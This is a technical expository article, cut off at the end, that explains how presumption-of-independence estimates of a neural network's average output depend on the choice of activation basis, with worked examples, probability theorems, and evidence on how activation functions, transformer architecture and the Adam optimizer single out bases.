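# Basis dependence of presumption-of-independence estimates of neural network behavior

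## What are presumption-of-independence estimates, and what is a basis?

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through many simple arithmetic steps, using weights set by training. The weights and a distribution of inputs determine the network's average output, but computing that average exactly is usually infeasible. People commonly estimate it by sampling, which means running the network on randomly drawn inputs and averaging the results. Presumption-of-independence estimates instead use the weights and a description of the input distribution, without running the network on any input. They carry a simplified description of the network's internal values (its activations) from layer to layer and compute the average output at the end. The simplification is to treat quantities as statistically independent unless there is a specific reason not to.

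The numbers that describe a layer's activations depend on the choice of coordinate axes. These numbers may be independent along one set of axes but strongly related along another, so an estimate that presumes independence can change with the axes even though the network stays the same.

The main reason to want such estimates is that sampling can miss rare failures. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that an AI system's catastrophic behavior could be so rare that no practical search over inputs would find a single case, so sampling would give an estimate of zero and leave the true risk unknown. The organization also hopes that such estimates will help explain why a network behaves as it does, including, according to its *Research update*, in cases where no explanation is short enough for a person to follow.

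These estimates already work well in favorable conditions. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tested an elaborate version on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of over 100. However, those networks had random weights, and the method's guarantees do not extend to trained networks.

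### A default guess, open to revision

Suppose we know the averages of two quantities, E[X] and E[Y], and want the average of their product. This equals E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y), where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), measures how much X and Y rise and fall together. If we know nothing about the covariance, we have no more reason to guess a positive value than a negative one, so zero is the obvious default. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) named this default the presumption of independence in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*.

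Their first example is the count of twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both hold with probability of about 1/ln² N, which gives about N/ln² N pairs. Further facts change this estimate. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which alone doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes lowers the estimate, and all the known corrections together raise it by about 30 percent. The independence assumption can also fail completely. For pairs of the form x and x + 1, it gives the same estimate of N/ln² N, but one of any two neighboring numbers is even, so the only such pair of primes is 2 and 3.

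Christiano and colleagues want to turn this style of reasoning into a procedure called a heuristic estimator. It takes a formal expression for some quantity, together with a set of arguments, and returns a best guess at the value. Each argument points out a piece of structure, such as the remark about odd numbers. A heuristic estimator is similar to a proof checker, but a proof checker gives no result until someone supplies a valid proof, while a heuristic estimator always returns a number and revises it as arguments come in. They list conditions that a good estimator should meet but know of no estimator that meets them all, so in practice there are only a handful of special-purpose methods.

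### Three levels of description

The standard test case for these methods is the multilayer perceptron. It multiplies the input vector by a matrix of weights, applies a fixed function to each entry of the result separately, multiplies by a second matrix, applies the function again, and so on, ending with a matrix. With two hidden layers this is

f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x)).

ReLU, the most common choice of function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of a hidden layer's vector belongs to one neuron. Many networks also add a constant vector b, the bias, after each multiplication, so the general linear step is x ↦ Ax + b.

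An exact calculation would have to track the full joint distribution of the activations, which quickly becomes too complicated to write down. Wu's undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), breaks approximate methods into two alternating steps. The first computes exactly how a layer changes the current description of the distribution. The second replaces the result with a simpler description of a chosen kind, which introduces all of the error. The methods differ mainly in how much the simpler description retains.

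**Mean propagation** keeps only the mean of each coordinate. A linear step takes the mean vector μ to Aμ + b, which is exact because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Nonlinear steps can introduce errors. If z is a standard normal variable (a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1), the average of z² is 1, but Christiano and colleagues note that mean propagation multiplies 0 by 0 and returns 0. In a ReLU network, the corresponding rule applies ReLU to the mean, which treats the activation as constant. Wu and colleagues use "mean propagation" for a method that also tracks the total variance of each layer, but from here on the term refers to means alone.

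**Diagonal propagation** adds a variance for each coordinate and sets every covariance between different coordinates to zero. Gast and Roth published formulas of this type for neural networks in 2018, as Wu and colleagues note. After a linear step, coordinate i has variance Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ²σⱼ², the usual formula for a sum of independent terms. The variances make a much better treatment of ReLU possible. If an activation is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then its mean after ReLU is

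μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and φ is the bell-shaped density itself. For μ = 0 this comes to σ/√(2π), or about 0.399σ. The average of the square is (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ), and subtracting the squared mean gives the new variance.

The formula for the mean also holds far out in the tails, where sampling fails. Wu's example is the one-neuron network ReLU(x − 10) with a standard normal input. Its output is nonzero with probability roughly 8 in 10²⁴, so no feasible number of samples would distinguish it from a network that always outputs zero. The formula, however, gives its mean directly.

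**Covariance propagation** keeps the mean vector and the full covariance matrix Σ, whose diagonal holds the variances. A linear step takes Σ to AΣAᵀ, again exactly (Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged). At a ReLU, the method treats the incoming activations as jointly Gaussian, computes the mean and covariance matrix that ReLU would produce from them, and passes on a Gaussian with those values. The means and variances come from the formulas above. The covariance of two neurons after ReLU has no simple formula, and Wu recommends computing it numerically. Wu and colleagues use an approximation, which for ReLU multiplies the old covariance by both neurons' probabilities of being positive.

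Christiano and colleagues regard the Gaussian assumption as an extension of the presumption of independence. Among all distributions with a given mean and covariance matrix, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so it adds the least structure beyond what the method has tracked. One can also track higher-order statistics called cumulants.

A range of compromises lies between diagonal and covariance propagation. For a layer of 256 neurons, the full matrix has 32,640 distinct covariances, most of which may be small. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a version in which the argument is a list of pairs (i, j), and the method tracks the covariances on the list and treats the rest as zero. Because i and j are coordinate numbers, the list has no meaning until someone specifies the coordinates.

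The three methods give different estimates for a network small enough to work out by hand. Its inputs, z₁ and z₂, are independent standard normal variables. A first linear map A produces x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂, which each have mean 0 and variance 1 and have a covariance of 0.8. A second linear map B adds x₁ and x₂, and ReLU is applied to the sum. The sum is Gaussian with variance 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6, so the true average output is 0.399 × √3.6, or 0.757. Covariance propagation gives exactly this value. Diagonal propagation sets the covariance to zero, so it uses a variance of 2 for the sum and gives 0.564. Mean propagation gives 0.

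### Turning the axes

Now plot x₁ and x₂ on a sheet of paper, x₁ across and x₂ up, with one dot for each of many random inputs. The dots form a long, thin cloud that leans to the right, because the two values tend to be large together. The horizontal and vertical lines along which one measures x₁ and x₂ are a basis for this plane. Leave the dots where they are and turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that one runs along the cloud and the other across it. Each dot now has new coordinates:

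u₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and u₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2.

For instance, the dot at (1, 1) becomes (√2, 0). The distances and angles between dots stay the same, but the statistics of the coordinates change: u₁ has variance 1.8, u₂ has variance 0.2, and their covariance is zero. Diagonal propagation describes the cloud exactly in the new axes, whereas it treats the cloud as round in the old ones.

In a layer with n neurons, the sheet of paper becomes an n-dimensional activation space, and a matrix Q does the turning. Q must be orthogonal, meaning that QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Orthogonal matrices include mirror reflections as well as true rotations, and "rotation" here refers to both.

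The same equation allows a rotation inside a network without any effect on its behavior. Where a matrix B directly follows a matrix A, one can insert QᵀQ between them, since it equals the identity, and then regroup:

BAx = B(QᵀQ)Ax = (BQᵀ)(QA)x.

The right-hand side is a network with weight matrices QA and BQᵀ instead of A and B. The vector passed between them is QAx instead of Ax, so every coordinate may be different, but the output is the same for every input. This kind of change is called a function-preserving reparameterization.

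We can apply it to the small network above, with the 45-degree turn as Q. The first matrix now produces u₁ and u₂, and the second computes √2u₁, which is x₁ + x₂ in the new coordinates. Diagonal propagation gives u₁ a variance of 1.8 and the sum a variance of 2 × 1.8 = 3.6, and returns 0.757, compared with 0.564 before the turn. The estimate depends on the basis in the sense that it changed even though the function, the input distribution and the propagation rule stayed the same. The true average cannot change in this way, and neither can a sampling estimate that uses the same draws, because both depend only on the network's outputs.

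In this example, the rotated basis happens to be the one in which independence holds. Researchers can also look for such a basis deliberately. The Alignment Research Center proposes modeling a layer's activations as a sum of feature directions whose strengths vary independently, and describes this as looking for a basis in which the presumption of independence approximately applies.

The trick requires two adjacent linear maps. ReLU is not linear, so rotating a vector before ReLU and rotating it back afterward can change the result. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by the same Q, we get (0, −√2), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and rotating back leaves (0, 0). We can still describe the activations in rotated coordinates just before or just after a ReLU, provided that a neighboring linear map undoes the rotation. But when ReLU acts, the vector has to be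 in the neuron basis, which has one axis for each neuron.

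## How far can a rotation move an estimate that treats activations as independent?

In the two-neuron network above, a 45-degree rotation raised the estimate from 0.564 to the true value of 0.757. Smaller rotations raise it by less, and for two Gaussian activations a short formula gives the effect of any angle.

### One layer at every angle

Suppose a hidden layer with no activation function has two jointly Gaussian activations, X₁ and X₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. The network outputs ReLU(X₁ + X₂). The sum has variance 2 + 2ρ, so the true average output is 0.399√(2 + 2ρ).

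Turning the axes by an angle θ gives the layer new coordinates:

u₁ = X₁ cos θ + X₂ sin θ and u₂ = −X₁ sin θ + X₂ cos θ.

Their variances are 1 + ρ sin 2θ and 1 − ρ sin 2θ, and their covariance is ρ cos 2θ. Diagonal propagation keeps the two variances and sets the covariance to zero. To find out what this implies about the original activations, rotate back, using X₁ = u₁ cos θ − u₂ sin θ and X₂ = u₁ sin θ + u₂ cos θ. Since the method now treats u₁ and u₂ as uncorrelated, the implied covariance of X₁ and X₂ is

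sin θ cos θ [(1 + ρ sin 2θ) − (1 − ρ sin 2θ)] = ρ sin² 2θ.

The method therefore recovers a fraction sin² 2θ of the true covariance, which is none in the neuron basis, half at 22.5 degrees and all at 45 degrees. The results for ρ = 0.9 are below.

| Angle θ | Implied variances of X₁ and X₂ | Implied covariance | Variance of X₁ + X₂ | Estimated output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.564 |
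| 22.5° | 1.45 and 0.55 | 0.45 | 2.9 | 0.679 |
| 45° | 1 and 1 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.778 |

The last row is exact. The estimate falls again beyond 45 degrees and returns to 0.564 at 90 degrees, because a 90-degree rotation only swaps the axes and flips one sign.

A rotation that improves the estimate for one output can worsen it for another. Both activations have variance 1, which the neuron basis gets right and the 22.5-degree basis in the middle row gets wrong, although the estimated output doesn't show this error. If the output were ReLU(X₁) alone, the neuron basis would give the correct average of 0.399, while the 22.5-degree basis would give 0.480, about 20 percent too high.

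For ReLU(X₁ + X₂), the worst choice of axes gives an estimate 27 percent too low. The error can be much larger for ReLU(X₁ − X₂) in the same layer. X₁ − X₂ has a true variance of only 0.2, so ReLU(X₁ − X₂) averages 0.178, but the neuron basis again gives 0.564, more than three times the true value. As ρ approaches 1, the true average shrinks toward zero and the estimate stays at 0.564, so the relative error has no upper limit.

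The choice of basis affects estimates of rare outputs more than estimates of the average output. The true probability that X₁ + X₂ exceeds 8 is about 20 in a million. The 22.5-degree basis gives 1.3 in a million, and the neuron basis gives 8 in a billion, which is too low by a factor of about 2,600. Tail probabilities are more sensitive because the variance appears in an exponent, roughly exp(−t²/2σ²) for a threshold t, while the average output grows with the square root of the variance.

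### The general formula

For a layer of n activations with covariance matrix Σ, a rotation Q turns the matrix into QΣQᵀ. Diagonal propagation keeps the diagonal of this matrix and discards the rest. In the original coordinates, it has replaced Σ by

Σ̂ = Qᵀ diag(QΣQᵀ) Q,

where diag sets every off-diagonal entry to zero. Nothing is lost only if QΣQᵀ had no off-diagonal entries to begin with, or in other words if Q diagonalizes Σ. Every covariance matrix has at least one such Q. Its rows are the eigenvectors of Σ, which point along the long and short directions of the cloud of activations, and the variances in those directions are the eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues all differ, Q is unique apart from the order and signs of the axes. If they are all equal, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix and every rotation works.

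The formula also limits how far a rotation can move the estimate. Consider a weighted sum of activations with weight vector w, and let q₁, …, qₙ be the new axes. The estimated variance of the sum is

Σₖ (qₖ · w)² (qₖᵀΣqₖ),

where the Σ with a subscript k denotes summation. This is the squared length of w times a weighted average of the variances along the axes. No direction has a variance below the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, or above the largest, λ_max. For activations with mean zero followed by a single ReLU, estimates in two different bases can therefore differ by a factor of at most √(λ_max/λ_min). In the example with ρ = 0.9 the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, so the limit is about 4.4. ReLU(X₁ − X₂) comes fairly close to it, with a factor of 3.2 between the neuron basis and the 45-degree one.

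In a wide layer, even weak correlations can spread the eigenvalues far apart. Suppose 256 Gaussian activations each have mean 0 and variance 1, every pair has a correlation of 0.1, and the output is the ReLU of their sum. Treating the activations as independent in the neuron basis gives the sum a variance of 256. The true variance is 256 + 256 × 255 × 0.1 = 6,784, because the many small covariances add up. The estimated average output is 6.4, while the true average is 32.9, about five times as large. A rotation with one axis along the direction (1, 1, …, 1) removes the error.

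Finding a rotation that diagonalizes Σ generally requires Σ itself, and diagonal propagation saves work by not computing Σ. The next layer will also have a different covariance matrix and will usually need a different rotation.

### Where the nonlinearity comes in

Means alone do not have this problem. A rotation takes the mean vector μ to Qμ, and rotating back gives QᵀQμ = μ. The linear step is exact for means and assumes no independence. It relies on linearity of expectation, which is one of the properties Christiano and colleagues want every heuristic estimator to have.

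If we remove the ReLU from the two-neuron example, the output is X₁ + X₂, and its estimated mean is 0 at every angle. The estimated variance still ranges from 2 to 3.8, but it does not affect the mean. If the network instead applied a nonlinear function such as squaring to the sum, the average output would equal the variance, and the three estimates would be 2, 2.9 and 3.8. Rotation also changes the estimate for ReLU, but by a smaller factor, because the average output depends on the square root of the variance.

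So the basis affects an estimated average in two stages. The method first drops some information, and which information it drops depends on the axes. The average output of a later nonlinearity then depends on the missing information. Mean propagation does not depend on the basis, even in a network with ReLUs, because it computes the network's output at the average input, and a function-preserving rotation cannot change that output. In the example, its estimate is 0 in every basis while the true average is 0.778, so estimates can agree across bases and still be wrong.

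### Zero correlation is not independence

For jointly Gaussian activations, a rotation that removes the covariances makes the coordinates fully independent. For other distributions it may not.

Let S₁ and S₂ be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. On a sheet of paper they give four dots, at the corners of a square. Turn the axes by 45 degrees and define

U = (S₁ + S₂)/√2 and V = (S₁ − S₂)/√2.

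The four dots now lie on the axes, at (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2). The covariance of U and V is (E[S₁²] − E[S₂²])/2, which is zero, but the two are dependent because whenever one is nonzero the other must be zero. The 45-degree turn that created independence in the Gaussian example has removed it here. The product U²V² is always 0, while independence predicts an average of E[U²]E[V²] = 1. For a turn by any angle θ, the average product of the squared coordinates is cos² 2θ, so the prediction is too high by sin² 2θ.

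The covariance matrix of the signs is the identity at every angle, so diagonal propagation loses no covariances and gives the same estimate in every basis. For the output ReLU(U + V), that estimate is 0.564. The true average is 0.707, because U + V equals √2S₁ and the output is therefore √2 half of the time and 0 otherwise. The estimate is too low because the method treats U + V as Gaussian, although it takes only two values.

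A more careful method keeps the exact distribution of each coordinate and assumes only that the coordinates are independent. In the basis of S₁ and S₂, it gives the correct average output, 0.707. In the basis of U and V, it assigns probability 1/16 to U + V = 2√2 and 1/4 to U + V = √2, which gives an average output of 0.530. This method's estimate therefore depends on the basis here, unlike the cruder one's, even though all covariances are zero in both bases.

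Some distributions, such as the uniform distribution on a circle of radius 1, have no basis in which the coordinates are independent. Mukherjee (2017), in *A Proof of the Herschel-Maxwell Theorem*, notes that if rotations leave a distribution unchanged and its variances are finite, then its coordinates are uncorrelated. But on the circle, each coordinate determines the other up to a sign. The average of x²y² is 1/8, while assuming independence gives 1/4. Rotating the axes changes neither number, so no rotation can correct the estimate.

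### Which distributions stay independent after a rotation?

The signs are independent along one pair of axes, but the coordinates of the points on the circle aren't independent along any pair. Three classical theorems show that a distribution can have independent coordinates along two truly different sets of axes only if it is at least partly Gaussian.

**The Herschel–Maxwell theorem** is the oldest of these results. In 1850, John Herschel asked how the errors of a ball dropped at a mark would be distributed in two perpendicular directions. James Clerk Maxwell used the same reasoning in 1860 for the velocities of gas molecules. In the modern form given by Bryc (1995) in *Normal Distribution*, if two variables X and Y are independent and their joint distribution stays the same under every rotation, then both are normal.

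The theorem has a short proof when X and Y have a continuous, positive probability density. Rotating by 90 degrees exchanges the axes, so both variables have the same density f. Their joint density is f(x)f(y) by independence, and it depends only on x² + y² by symmetry. We can therefore write log f(x) as h(x²), where h(s) + h(t) depends only on s + t and so equals h(s + t) + h(0). The only continuous functions with this property are straight lines, h(s) = h(0) + As, so f(x) = Ce^(Ax²). A must be negative for the total probability to be finite, so f is a bell curve. Mukherjee proves the theorem without assuming that a density exists.

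Maxwell's use of the theorem is also an early case of a questionable presumption of independence. He justified the assumption by saying that the velocity components are "at right angles to each other and independent", but being at right angles does not make them statistically independent. Gyenis (2017), in *Maxwell and the normal distribution*, suggests that Maxwell may have confused statistical independence, which means that fixing one component leaves the probabilities of the others unchanged, with the idea that fixing one component leaves the others free to take any value.

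**The Kac–Bernstein theorem** does not require symmetry. If X and Y are independent, and X + Y and X − Y are also independent, then X and Y are normal. Up to scale, the sum and difference are the coordinates after a 45-degree rotation, so one rotation is enough. Mark Kac assumed independence at every angle, but Bryc points out that his proof used only 45 degrees. Sergei Bernstein found the result independently. Gelbaum (1985), in *Some Theorems in Probability Theory*, proves the same result for any rotation that is not a multiple of 90 degrees, provided the variables have finite variance.

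Bryc's proof also works with logarithms of densities. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the log densities of X and Y, after a change of scale. If the sum and difference are independent, their joint log density splits into a function of one plus a function of the other:

Q₁(s + d) + Q₂(s − d) = a(s) + b(d).

Differentiating once with respect to s and once with respect to d makes the right-hand side vanish and leaves Q₁″(s + d) = Q₂″(s − d). Since s + d and s − d can vary separately, both sides must be constant. The log densities are therefore quadratic, so the densities are again bell curves. To cover variables without smooth densities, Bryc adds independent Gaussian noise to each, then shows that removing the noise leaves a normal variable.

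Ryu and Kim (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Proof of the Kac-Bernstein Theorem*, give a more intuitive argument for why mixing causes dependence. It uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a variable is. A rotation leaves the joint entropy of the coordinates unchanged, but mixing independent variables of equal variance raises the sum of their separate entropies unless the variables are Gaussian. For independent coordinates, that sum equals the joint entropy, so any surplus means the coordinates have become dependent. In the discrete example of the random signs, S₁ and S₂ have one bit of entropy each. After the 45-degree rotation, U and V have 1.5 bits each, but their joint entropy is still two bits. Ryu and Kim extend their proof to n variables with finite variances and a mixing matrix with no zero entries. If all n new coordinates are independent, all n original variables must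 be Gaussian.

**The Darmois–Skitovich theorem** needs only two of the new coordinates. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent, and form the weighted sums

L₁ = a₁X₁ + … + aₙXₙ and L₂ = b₁X₁ + … + bₙXₙ,

with no weight equal to zero. If L₁ and L₂ are independent, every Xᵢ is normal. When some weights are zero, the conclusion still holds for each variable that has a nonzero weight in both sums. For identically distributed variables, Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Characterization theorems* puts the result as an equivalence, in which nonzero weights that make the two sums independent exist if and only if the variables are normal.

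The weights still matter when the variables are Gaussian. Independent Gaussian variables with variances of 1.8 and 0.2 become correlated after a 45-degree rotation, as in the small network of the previous section. Variables remain independent under every rotation only if they are Gaussian and have equal variances.

The theorems also cover rotations that mix only some of the coordinates. If three activations are independent and stay independent after the first two are rotated by 30 degrees, the first two must be Gaussian, but the third can have any distribution. *Rigid characterizations of probability measures through independence, with applications* (Courtade, 2024) proves a general version for distributions that split into independent parts along several different pairs of perpendicular subspaces. Such a distribution can have any shape within the subspaces that no split divides, but must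 be Gaussian in the rest of the space.

An activation just after a ReLU that is exactly zero on a sizable share of inputs and positive on others cannot be Gaussian. These results therefore imply that if such activations are independent in the neuron basis, any two rotated coordinates that both give weight to the same activation are dependent. A method that presumes independence in both bases is inconsistent unless it also treats the activations as Gaussian, as covariance propagation does.

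The theorems do not quantify the dependence, which can be very weak for any one pair of coordinates in a wide layer. One example applies a rotation whose entries are all ±1/√n to n independent random signs. Such a rotation exists for n = 2 and n = 256. The average product of the squares of any two new coordinates is 1 − 2/n, whereas it would be 1 if they were independent. This average is 0 for two signs, as before, and 0.992 for 256. But it is below 1 for all 32,640 pairs of the 256 coordinates, and these small differences add up. Because rotations preserve length, the squares of the 256 coordinates always sum to exactly 256. If the coordinates were independent, that sum would vary between inputs with a standard deviation of about 23.

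## Which bases do architecture and training single out?

The rotations discussed so far act between two linear maps. Most networks also contain elementwise nonlinearities such as ReLU, which act on each coordinate separately and rule out almost every rotation. Training can also give some axes a special role, even where the architecture treats all axes alike.

### What passes through an activation function?

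Suppose we apply an invertible matrix A just before an activation function g. The network can still compute the same function if there is an invertible matrix B with

g(Ax) = B g(x) for every x,

because the next weight matrix can then absorb the inverse of B. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which matrices A have this property.

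Their argument compares derivatives. Differentiating coordinate i of both sides with respect to xⱼ gives

g′(aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢₙxₙ) aᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ g′(xⱼ).

Suppose row i of A has a second nonzero entry besides aᵢⱼ, in column m. If we vary xₘ and hold xⱼ fixed, the right-hand side stays the same, but the left-hand side changes because the slope of a nonlinear function is not constant. So each row of A can have only one nonzero entry, and since A is invertible, these entries lie in different columns. A can therefore only reorder the coordinates and rescale each one.

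Rescaling by a factor c is permitted if the activation function g satisfies g(cx) = k g(x) for some constant k and every x.

| Activation function | Changes of coordinates that pass through | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Permutations with positive rescaling | ReLU(cx) = c ReLU(x) when c is positive, while a negative c swaps the flat and sloped sides |
| tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 | Permutations with sign changes | The limits force k = ±1, and the slope at zero forces c = k |
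| GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU equal to xΦ(x) | Permutations | The slope at zero forces k = c, which leaves Φ(cx) = Φ(x) and so c = 1 |
| None (a linear layer) | Every invertible matrix | B can equal A |

*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) notes an older result for tanh networks. Sussmann proved in 1992 that if two such networks with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons compute the same function, they differ only by permutations and sign flips.

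Godfrey and colleagues also transformed the inputs to one ReLU layer of a small trained image classifier, froze everything up to that layer, and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy when the transformation was a random permutation with positive rescaling than when it was a random rotation.

Diagonal propagation gives the same estimate under the symmetries of ReLU, which are positive rescaling and reordering of neurons. Suppose we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number d and divide its outgoing weights by d. The neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ before ReLU become dμ and dσ. The ratio μ/σ doesn't change, so the mean after ReLU, μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), is d times the old one, and the variance is d² times the old one. Dividing the outgoing weights by d cancels both factors in the next linear step. Reordering the neurons only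 reorders the terms of a sum, so it doesn't change the estimate either.

Other matrices do not generally preserve diagonal estimates. If only coordinate j of a layer varies, with variance 1, a matrix M turns the layer's covariance matrix into mmᵀ, where m is column j of M. When m has two nonzero entries, their product is a covariance. Diagonal propagation discards this covariance, which changes the estimated variance of some weighted sum. M therefore preserves every diagonal estimate only if it does no more than reorder and rescale the coordinates.

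Together, these two facts remove the ambiguity for ReLU neurons, because any linear change of coordinates that commutes with the ReLU also leaves the diagonal estimate unchanged. The ambiguity remains only where no elementwise function acts. There, almost any rotation can change the estimate, and a layer of 256 coordinates has 32,640 independent angles of rotation.

### Where does a transformer leave the axes free?

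Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain many vector spaces without an elementwise function. A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer reads this vector through weight matrices and adds its result back through another. Some layers are MLPs with one hidden layer of neurons, and the others are attention layers, which move information between tokens. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. The dot products of queries and keys determine the weight on each token's value, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values multiplied by an output matrix.

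The coordinates inside an attention head are largely arbitrary. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that multiplying all queries by any invertible matrix Λ and all keys by the inverse transpose of Λ leaves every dot product unchanged. Because Λ can stretch the space, lengths and angles there have no fixed meaning either. The value vectors can also be multiplied by any invertible matrix, since the head only takes weighted sums of them and the output matrix can undo the change. The same freedom exists in any linear bottleneck, where one matrix compresses a vector and the next expands it, as in the low-rank adapters commonly used to fine-tune language models.

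Many transformers use rotary position encoding, which reduces the freedom of queries and keys. It groups their coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. Λ must commute with all of these rotations. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) shows that Λ can then only rotate and rescale each pair. In a head with 128 dimensions, this leaves 128 adjustable numbers out of 16,384. Λ can still rotate a pair by 45 degrees, like the rotation that corrected the small network's estimate. The value space keeps its full freedom, because rotary encoding does not act on it.

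Every layer adds to the same residual stream vector, so a rotation of the stream has to be the same at every layer. *ARO* (2026) describes how applying one rotation to all the matrices that read from the stream or write to it leaves the transformer's function unchanged.

Normalization can limit which rotations preserve the network's form. Most transformers rescale the residual vector before each layer uses it. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate i by a learned gain γᵢ. A rotation Q does not affect the division, because it preserves length. But to keep the same form, the rotated network needs new gains γ′ such that γ′ᵢQᵢⱼ = Qᵢⱼγⱼ for all i and j. If the old gains all differ, each row of Q can have only one nonzero entry, which leaves only permutations with sign changes. Sweeney notes that every rotation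 is allowed again if we multiply the gains into the next weight matrices.

LayerNorm, an older method, first subtracts the average of the coordinates. Sweeney finds that with the gains in place, the only transformations still allowed are permutations and a sign flip of the whole vector. If we absorb the gains here too, the only remaining restriction comes from the subtraction, which removes the component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Any rotation that keeps this direction fixed is then allowed, so LayerNorm singles out one direction but not a full set of axes.

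Yao and colleagues propose a general rule for such cases. If a reparameterization preserves the function but changes a quantity computed from the activations, that quantity is a property of the parameterization, not the model. By this rule, a diagonal estimate computed in the residual stream's coordinates depends partly on how the weights happen to be stored.

### Training gives some coordinates unusual statistics

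Two parameterizations of the same function can train differently. For example, multiplying a head's queries by c and dividing its keys by c doesn't change the output, but *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that it scales one set of gradients up and the other down. So training could single out a basis that the architecture does not.

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tested the prediction that the residual stream has no special axes. If a model represents a feature along a random direction, the feature contributes only about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates, so no coordinate should stand out. But Tim Dettmers had found that some coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer,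 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value for at least one token in a test batch of about 131,000.

They also measured the kurtosis of the activations, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. They computed it across the coordinates of each activation vector and averaged over many tokens. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like draws from a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3. A vector with only one nonzero coordinate out of 1,280 has a kurtosis of almost 1,280. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3. After a random rotation, it was almost exactly 3, so the high kurtosis was tied to the original axes.

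Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes:

- **Layer normalization.** They trained a model with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates and so works identically in every rotated basis. It performed as well as the original, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.
- **Rounding in the forward pass.** Computers store numbers with finite precision, which might favor keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But when they rotated the trained model's weights, its loss barely changed.
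- **Rounding during training.** They trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models reached essentially the same loss as the original, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

The last experiment also suggests that the outliers build up when many layers share a basis. In one model, all layers used the same rotation, and the heavy tails appeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their computation, not in those of the residual stream. In another model, each read or write had its own rotation, and the heavy tails almost vanished.

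The remaining possible cause was Adam, the optimizer that trained the model. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, which gives the same path in any rotated basis. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradients. If the gradient for two weights is (2, 1), SGD moves along (2, 1), but Adam's first step has the same size for both weights, so it moves along (1, 1). In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (2.12, −0.71), and Adam's step is along (1, −1). Turned back to the original axes, that step is along (1.41, 0), which is 45 degrees away from the step Adam took without the rotation.

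Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only tentatively, because they had reached that conclusion by ruling out other causes. Other researchers later tested it directly by training a language model with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum, which is also unaffected by rotating the basis. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *S2D* (2026) cites the same contrast as part of its evidence that the size of outliers is mostly a by-product of optimization.

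Adam and SGD differ in more than their treatment of the axes, so comparing them does not isolate that factor. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) comes closer with OrthoAdam, which runs Adam on gradients in rotated coordinates, and reports that this effectively eliminates the outliers. Together with the 12-million-parameter comparison, this is strong evidence that Adam's dependence on the axes causes most of the effect, at least in models of the sizes tested.

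The axes that Adam singles out are not necessarily better than others. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that, in a matrix-fitting problem, a rotation changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size but changed gradient descent's solution by no more than rounding error. Across twelve instances, however, the rotation did not systematically affect how well Adam recovered the target. The axes singled out also depend on the optimizer. For instance, *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) describes the optimizer SOAP as Adam in a rotated basis.

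### Do separately trained models share a basis?

If training aligned every feature with an axis, two models trained from different random starting points should differ mainly in the order and perhaps the signs of their coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, found a very different pattern in nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream.

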